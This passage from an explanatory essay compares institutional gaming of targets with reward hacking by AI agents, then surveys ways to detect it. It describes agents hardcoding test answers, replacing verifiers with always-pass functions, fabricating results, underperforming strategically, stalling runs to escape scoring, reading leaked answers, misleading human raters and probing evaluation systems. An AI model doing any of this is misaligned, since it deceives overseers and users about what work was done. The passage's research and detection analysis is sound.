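The worker with 100 hours produces output of each kind equal to 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it. Suppose both kinds are equally valuable but the grader rewards only one, so *w* is 1 for both, while *r* is 1 for the graded kind and 0 for the other. If *k* is 0, the best split is 50/50. If *k* is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5. Hours are divided in proportion to the squares of the weights, so 80 go to the graded work and 20 to the other, and total value falls from 141.4 to 134.2. If *k* is 1, all 100 hours go to the graded work.

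Dividing each weight by *w* gives what Wang and Huang call a distortion index, which developers could estimate before releasing a model. They go too far in saying that a graded quality with an index below 1 will get too little effort. If *r* falls to 0.8 in the example with *k* at 0.5, the index for the graded work is 0.9, but that work still gets about 76 of the 100 hours. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the qualities that compete with it.

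They also argue that graders fall behind as agents get more tools, because an agent can use each tool well or badly both alone and in combination with others. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give graders 55 qualities to check (10 for individual tools and 45 for pairs), and 20 tools give them 210 (20 and 190). A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 48% with 20. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since a check of the final result can catch mistakes in many combinations at once.

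Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from real training. In February 2026, the company found that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

Graders can also err in the opposite direction. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight *reward models*, which are AI systems that score other models' answers, on pairs of a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and style. When the flawed answer had necessary caveats removed, one reward model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. A model trained to score well with that reward model would probably learn to sound more certain than it should. The experiment shows only that a model could exploit this error, because nobody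 trained one to do so.

Not all over-optimisation is effort shifting in the strict sense. A model has shifted effort if it gets better at mathematics while its explanations get worse, or if its developers train it mostly on material that resembles a particular benchmark. Such training is like a teacher working from past papers, and the skills the model gains are real. Anthropic's case, in which a model adds caveats that apply to nothing, is closer to coaching because those caveats do not make its answers more honest.

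### Thresholds and special-casing

Many code graders give full marks for passing a fixed set of tests and nothing for going further, like an exam with a pass mark. *Special-casing* is writing a solution that passes the visible tests but does not solve the general problem. In one example from Quan and colleagues, the task is to write a program that groups similar documents, and the grader runs it on known documents. The exploit is to write the expected group numbers into the program instead of a grouping method.

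In Thaman's reconstruction of the pattern, an agent has to sort files into categories such as "tax" and "medical". Its program lists the five file names in the visible tests with their correct categories. It passes all five tests but gets none of 200 other files right.

Special-casing only partly matches threshold effects. A teacher who tutors a pupil from 62 to 65 produces three marks' worth of learning, whereas the file-sorting program gains no general ability to sort documents. In that respect special-casing is more like Texarkana, where contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. The threshold does explain why an agent would stop at special-casing, since a general solution would score no higher.

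### Underperformance as a ratchet

A factory manager who expects a good year to raise next year's target has a reason to hold back. An AI model could have a similar reason if a high score would lead its developers to retrain it, restrict it or give it harder work. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier studies for several behaviours in capable models, including strategic underperformance, but did not test for it in their own experiment.

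The ratchet calculation implies that a manager who cares nothing about next year has no reason to underperform deliberately. The same should be true of a model that optimizes only for its score on the current task.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes one such model, which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on 80 real training tasks they knew to be hackable. The model went to great lengths to raise its score on the current task, but the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond that task. A strong tendency to hack therefore does not imply a tendency to underperform, which would require the model to consider later consequences.

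Ordinary training also discourages deliberate underperformance, because low-scoring attempts get little reward and so become rarer. Underperformance is more plausible in tests given after training, when a low score no longer changes the model. This pairing has the least evidence of any.

### Selective counting

A school that excuses weak pupils from an exam raises its pass rate without falsifying any marks. An AI developer can similarly raise its published score by testing many versions of a model, or running one version many times, and publishing only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 3.7 points above the versions' true level. The developer reports that score accurately, but readers need to know about the other 19 to interpret it.

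The developer makes that selection, not the model. An agent can do something similar if the grader ignores unfinished runs. In another of Thaman's reconstructions, an agent has to fix failing tests, and the grader excludes any run that takes longer than 120 seconds. The agent writes code that keeps retrying a database connection for more than 300 seconds, so the run counts as "incomplete" rather than as a failure. Thaman's own scoring gives no credit for such runs.

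### Leaked answers and weak checks

Reading a leaked answer is gaming when it defeats the purpose of the task but leaves no false record. Phan and colleagues built tasks that tempt agents to do this. In one, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, but merely noticing that it exists does not.

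Another task asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it searched the computer for a colleague's work. In its recorded reasoning, it concluded that it should not look at or copy that work, but its next command opened the file. Reading the designs was gaming, and presenting one as its own would also have been a false claim about who did the work.

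Agents can also exploit a *parser*, the part of a grader that reads the output and checks its format. In Thaman's reconstruction, an agent has to summarise the themes in 2.3 gigabytes of customer-support messages. The format check requires at least one theme and accepts a summary of any length, so the agent submits a single theme called "general" with the summary "Various." without reading any of the messages. A hospital does the equivalent when it counts a trolley in a hallway as a bed.

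### Invented results and altered graders

Two kinds of reward hacking correspond to falsification. One is fabrication in the ordinary sense, such as the invented accuracy figures in Thaman's benchmark. The other is *tampering*, which means changing the grader or the data it reads instead of the work being graded. Quan and colleagues give the example of a number puzzle in which the agent replaces the function that verifies answers with one that always reports a pass. Changing the grader can falsify every later result, whereas a clerk who alters a waiting time falsifies only one record.

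The evidence that training leads to tampering comes mostly from artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do, but this happened in less than 1% of cases in new settings. The review calls the overall evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal.

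Anthropic's 80 hackable tasks were more realistic, because they had been used in actual training or prepared for it. A model trained on them would also tamper with its reward function in simulations. But Anthropic chose those tasks for their flaws, so the result does not show how often normal training would produce such a model.

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into producing work that graders find hard to assess, a behavior they name after Campbell. This would damage the measure without falsifying records or altering code, so it would be gaming rather than tampering.

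| Human response | AI counterpart | Example | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort shifting | Over-optimising length, style or one benchmark | Needless disclaimers (Anthropic) | Well, if the graded quality really improves; otherwise closer to coaching |
| Threshold effect | Special-casing visible tests | Group numbers written into a program (Quan and colleagues) | Partly, because nothing improves |
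| Ratchet effect | Underperforming to avoid retraining or harder work | Strategic underperformance in studies cited by Beigi and colleagues | Uncertain, because it requires concern for later consequences |
| Selective counting | Reporting the best of many runs or versions | Stalled runs that drop out of the score (Thaman) | Well, but often the developer is responsible |
| Bending the rules | Reading leaked answers, exploiting parsers | Opening a colleague's protein designs (Phan and colleagues) | Well, if the expectations are clear |
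| Falsification | Tampering, inventing results | Invented figures and an empty model file (Thaman) | Closely for invented results; tampering can do wider damage |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Training can strengthen a hack that nobody chose, whereas a hospital games a target because somebody there sees a loophole and uses it. Beigi and colleagues show how one model's reasoning about the same sorting task changed during training. At step 20, it sorted the list. By step 40, it was submitting an object programmed to report itself equal to anything the tests compared it with, and it apparently believed that this was a correct solution. At step 80, it was unsure. At step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

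The trick earned its reward at both step 40 and step 140. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, but the reward would have had the same effect either way. Classifying a hack by whether it defeats the purpose of the task avoids the question of intent. The lack of a clear intention does affect the remedy, though. Anthropic could return its model to a version from before it learned to pile on disclaimers, but a hospital can't undo what its staff have learned.

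Hacks can also spread to tasks where they earn no reward. The same Anthropic model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer, apparently out of habit from tasks that did mention one. A person who did this would seem confused about who was judging the work, so "gaming" describes it poorly.

The rules for AI agents are also less clear than those in a hospital, where a written definition usually specifies when timing starts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploits of a flawed reward and exploits of a poorly constrained environment, and notes that fixing the environment often means enforcing constraints that designers had left implicit. An agent that looks up an existing proof may be doing what its user wants, or may be cheating if the user described the task as an interview. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues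 changed one sentence in a chess task, from asking the agent to beat the best chess algorithms to asking it to demonstrate its ability against other players. Some agents may have interpreted the original wording as permission to use a chess program.

The absence of reward hacking can be equally hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents sometimes appear to behave safely because they misunderstand the task. If an agent never finds a loophole, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would exploit one.

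The categories also overlap. A single run may read a hidden answer, invent the steps that should have led to it and edit the checker. Thaman records every category that applies but chooses each run's main category by a fixed order that puts tampering first, so this run would count mainly as tampering. Quan and colleagues group test modification, copied answer keys and hardcoded solutions under "evaluation gaming", which Thaman would split into three categories. Two studies could therefore report different shares of tampering for the same behaviour.

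Finally, a run can be both correct and exploitative, as o3's log search was. Whether such a run counts as reward hacking depends on whether the user wants to measure the answer or the skill. The run was a success for a user who only needed the identifiers, since o3 returned the right ones sooner than it would have by the honest route. But it was reward hacking if the user was testing whether o3 could search a log with no index, because the score gave no evidence of that skill.

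## Telling the kinds apart in AI systems

A score does not show whether an AI agent did the work, copied the answer or changed the grader, so investigators need other evidence, as they do with hospitals and schools. Much of this evidence is easier to collect for AI agents, because an agent works inside a computer that can record every command, and researchers can give it the same task again under different conditions.

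| Evidence | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent has not seen | Special-casing | Shortcuts that happen to pass, correct answers the agent copied |
| Recalculating the result | Invented results, altered graders | Correct answers the agent copied |
| Tasks with no honest solution | Any hack that succeeds | Failed hacks, how often agents hack ordinary tasks |
| File and command logs | Leakage, tampering | Special-casing, memorised answers |
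| Rewritten questions | Memorised answers | Hacks that work on any question, such as tampering |
| Recorded reasoning and self-reports | What the agent apparently understood | Hacks it does not mention or recognise |
| Tests of ungraded qualities | Effort shifting | How the graded score rose |

### Hidden tests and recalculated results

A program that only lists the expected answers to the visible tests will usually fail on new ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well hidden tests expose such programs. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with tests the agent could read and edit, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

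Three agents together produced 14 submissions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks. Three were *heuristic solutions*, shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a heuristic solution that also passed the hidden tests.

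Adding more hidden tests catches more shortcuts, but it also rejects more genuine attempts that contain small mistakes. A shortcut that gives the right answer for 90% of possible inputs has a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests, but only a 4% chance of passing 30. A genuine attempt that fails on 1% of inputs has a 10% chance of failing at least one of ten tests, and a 26% chance of failing at least one of 30. Somebody still has to read the code to tell a shortcut from a mistake.

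Hidden tests also can't detect a failure that none of them checks for. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to generate 14,601 training tasks for agents and another to review them. The second model flagged 76% of the tasks for having tests too weak to ensure that an agent had done the whole job, and another 11% for giving away the answer. These assessments came from a single model, but repairing or dropping the flagged tasks raised the trained agent's score on a separate benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, which suggests that many of the flaws were real.

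If an agent reports a result instead of submitting a program, someone else can recalculate it, as Thaman did to catch invented accuracy figures. Recalculating outside the agent's workspace also defeats tampering, because the agent cannot reach the grader. But a correct answer copied from a leaked file still passes this check.

### Tasks with no honest solution

To find out how many hacks a detector misses, researchers need runs they already know are hacks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, produced such runs by making programming tasks impossible to pass honestly. In one task, the written instructions describe a function that should return 2 for a certain input, but they changed the test to expect 3. In a second version of each task, they kept the original test and added another that contradicts it. They told agents to follow the written instructions, leave the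 tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so an agent that passes must have departed from its instructions.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the other benchmark, which consists of short contest problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered test.

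These rates depended heavily on the conditions. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the contest problems with contradictory tests when given looser instructions, compared with 1% under the strictest instructions. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

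A pass on an impossible task shows that the agent broke the rules, but not how. Zhong and colleagues used another AI model to classify the hacks on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks by method. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing. Two models with the same cheating rate can therefore differ in how much of their cheating is tampering.

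Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a user would want. The agents had explicit instructions not to touch the tests, so correcting one was still a violation, but it is weaker evidence that they would cheat on a sound task. Gabor and colleagues' own results support this caution. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded test answers in only 0.7% of the 145 problems with sound tests, but in four of the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some correct solutions.

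In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants hacks in command-line tasks in a form that a program can recognise. Detecting these hacks does not depend on a reviewer's judgement, but the method cannot give the same certainty about hacks that nobody planted.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

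### File and command logs

Logs are the best evidence of leakage, because a copied answer looks the same as one the agent worked out. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) give agents machine-learning tasks in which a single test score determines success. Each run starts in a fresh workspace that logs every change to the code and every file the agent opens. These logs can show whether the agent changed how the score was calculated or read test data it was supposed to leave alone during training.

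A missing log entry can also be evidence of fabrication. If an agent reports that its prediction model is 91% accurate, but the log contains no command that tested the model, the agent probably invented the figure.

Logs are less useful for detecting special-casing, because the agent is supposed to write code into the solution file. They can also raise false alarms. Google's Gemini agent edited or deleted the testing script in six of Gabor and colleagues' 145 problems with sound tests, but its solution was correct every time. The researchers think it deleted the scripts because its training had taught it to tidy up after itself. Rerunning the original tests shows whether a change to the script affected the score.

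Investigators can also re-examine old logs to answer new questions. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records it had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating the search found. The agency warns that it may have missed others. In Phoenix, by contrast, inspectors could not re-examine the printed appointment requests that hospital staff had destroyed.

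METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that no agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but a collection of known incidents is unlikely to include any in which the agent successfully erased the evidence.

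### Rewritten questions

Researchers can test whether an agent learned a benchmark's answers during training by rewriting the questions, for example with different names and numbers, and checking whether the score falls. The agent's logs don't reveal this memorization because it doesn't need to open a file to find the answers. Recalculating the answers doesn't reveal it either, because they are correct.

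The rewritten questions may be harder, so the comparison needs a model that could not have seen the originals. In an invented example, a new model scores 90% on the original questions and 72% on the rewritten ones. An older model, trained before the benchmark existed, scores 60% and 57%. If the rewriting made the questions three points harder for both models, memorised answers account for the other 15 points of the new model's 18-point fall. Researchers used the same method to compare waiting times in England and Scotland.

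Memorised answers inflate an agent's score even if it breaks no rule during the test. The agent is like Koretz's job applicants, who learned the 40 words on the way to the vocabulary test. But if it learned a general method from the old questions, it should also do well on the new ones, and that part of the gain is real.

Developers can reduce leakage by keeping test questions private, but an agent with internet access may still find published answers during the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. Evaluators could detect this form of leakage by checking a log of the model's web requests.

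### AI judges and human reviewers

Nobody can read every log, so researchers increasingly ask another AI model to look for hacks. Gabor and colleagues found that this worked better than hidden tests on their contest problems. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge missed no known hack and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. On the other problems, it missed two hacks, both involving a faulty test. But there were only 12 confirmed hacks in total, and missing two of 12 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 48%.

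The researchers also reviewed mainly submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would not count against any of them. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because every pass is a known violation. On those tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that AI judges caught 86% to 89% of hacks in the short contest problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger software projects.

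Quan and colleagues found a similar weakness in a broader comparison. They asked six models to act as judges and give a suspicion score to each of 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best judge had a 96% chance of scoring a random hack above a random honest example, and the worst had an 82% chance, compared with 50% for guessing. The four strongest judges that completed every dataset were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tasks involving tools. Those datasets also differed from the others in subject and labelling, so length may not be the only cause.

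Accuracy also depended on the type of hack. These four judges correctly classified at least 98% of the examples about reward tampering, but only 79% to 92% of those about evaluation gaming, which includes special-casing. A grader rewritten to approve everything is probably easier to recognise than a program that only looks like a general solution. About half the examples in the comparison were hacks. Hacks should be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be wrong, as in the calculation about honest classrooms.

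Most of these comparisons rely at some point on human reviewers, who can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, examined this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. People with limited time judged answers to reading and programming questions whose correct answers were already known. After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more correct. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming questions. Without a separate measure of correctness, the rise in approval would have made the training look successful.

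### Recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this record can suggest whether a hack was a misunderstanding. Ivison and colleagues found a clear example in TMAX-9B, a small model they had trained to use a computer's command line. Its task was to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but its solution read the key directly from the cipher's internal data. The model wrote that its solution "cheats by accessing feal_key directly" and that it needed to fix this. It then reasoned that the instructions did not prohibit reading the key, and submitted the solution.

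In a second case, the same model accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the grader probably checked only the final state of the files. This was fabrication, whereas reading the key in the first case was gaming. Both submissions scored zero, so the graders had already caught them. The model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the problem in both cases. Both cases came from a light check, which is not enough to estimate how often the model does this.

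Such clear statements are unusual, and AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning at all. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. When models did consider the rules, they sometimes broke them anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

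Actions are also better evidence than reasoning for detecting a hack. Quan and colleagues tested one of their best judges on different versions of 800 examples. With the full record, the judge had a 98% chance of ranking a hack as more suspicious than an honest example. Removing the reasoning lowered this to 95%, but keeping only the reasoning lowered it to 65%.

### Self-reports and confessions

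Investigators can also ask the model what it did. When AISI did this, models did not reliably admit that they had tried to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some described a prohibited action as allowed, which could reflect a misunderstanding.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make such reports more honest through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), they trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate "confession" after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. A grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model could admit to hacking a task without lowering its reward. The governor of Georgia used a similar approach in Atlanta when he asked that honest witnesses not face prosecution.

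The trained model's confessions often disclosed faults that its main answer had left out, and they became modestly more honest with training. However, a confession can only include faults that the model recognises. Early in its training, the model that Beigi and colleagues studied apparently classed its trick for passing a sorting test as a correct solution, so a confession would not have reported the trick as a fault.

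### Current cheating rates

The most recent comparison of many models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal by defeating its purpose, or does something that should be off limits. The table combines rates from the tracker with others relayed by a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

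| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates combine several mechanisms. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. It did free the space, so this is closer to output distortion than to tampering. An average can also obscure how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats in 4% of runs in every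 scenario.

A low rate on these scenarios does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

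### Running the same task again

Vaid's experiments would be very hard to run in schools or hospitals. In some of them, groups differed only in whether a teammate's cheat was labeled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, and most copied a rejected one. A similar study of teachers would need thousands of them to face identical situations without hearing about one another.

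Repeated runs also make rare behaviour easier to find. An agent that cheats in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of never cheating in 50 runs, but will almost certainly cheat at least once in 500.

Investigators can also close a loophole and see what the agent does without it. In an invented example, an agent's new version passes 140 of 200 programming tasks, up from 80. Suppose the original 80 passes were honest and the new version still solves those tasks honestly. The investigators then check the 60 extra passes:

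| Check | Passes explained | Explanation | Gain still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | – | – | 60 |
| Log of changes to the tests | 6 | Tampering | 54 |
| Log of opened files | 9 | Leaked answers | 45 |
| Hidden tests, then reading the code | 10 | Special-casing | 35 |
| Hidden tests, then reading the code | 4 | Honest mistakes that the visible tests missed | 31 |
| Rewritten questions | 6 | Probably memorised answers | 25 |

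The investigators now close the loopholes and rerun the 25 tasks that the agent tampered with, special-cased or solved with leaked answers. The agent solves 11 of them. The new version can therefore solve at least 116 tasks (80 + 25 + 11), so 36 of the 60 extra passes reflect real ability. The 11 were still hacks in the original runs, and a user who leaves the loopholes open may get hacks again. To check for effort shifting, the investigators would also need to compare qualities that the tests don't measure, such as how easy the two versions' code is to maintain.

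### Whether there is an intent to discover

Repeated runs make an agent's behaviour easier to predict, but they can make its intent harder to define. TMAX-9B first decided to fix its solution to the cipher task, then to submit it unchanged. If researchers restarted it from the moment it noticed the problem, it might fix the solution in some runs and submit the shortcut in others. The reasoning from one run would then describe only that run. People also change their minds, but a hospital scheduler has one history, and investigators can compare the scheduler's account with emails and colleagues' memories.

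Even so, models can have fairly stable tendencies. Gray Swan's rates differ greatly between models given the same scenarios, and Vaid found that cheating carried over to new tasks. When agents were given a new problem with no examples from teammates, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A developer deciding whether to rely on an agent benefits more from knowing how often it takes a shortcut, and under which instructions, than from knowing what it seemed to intend in a single run.
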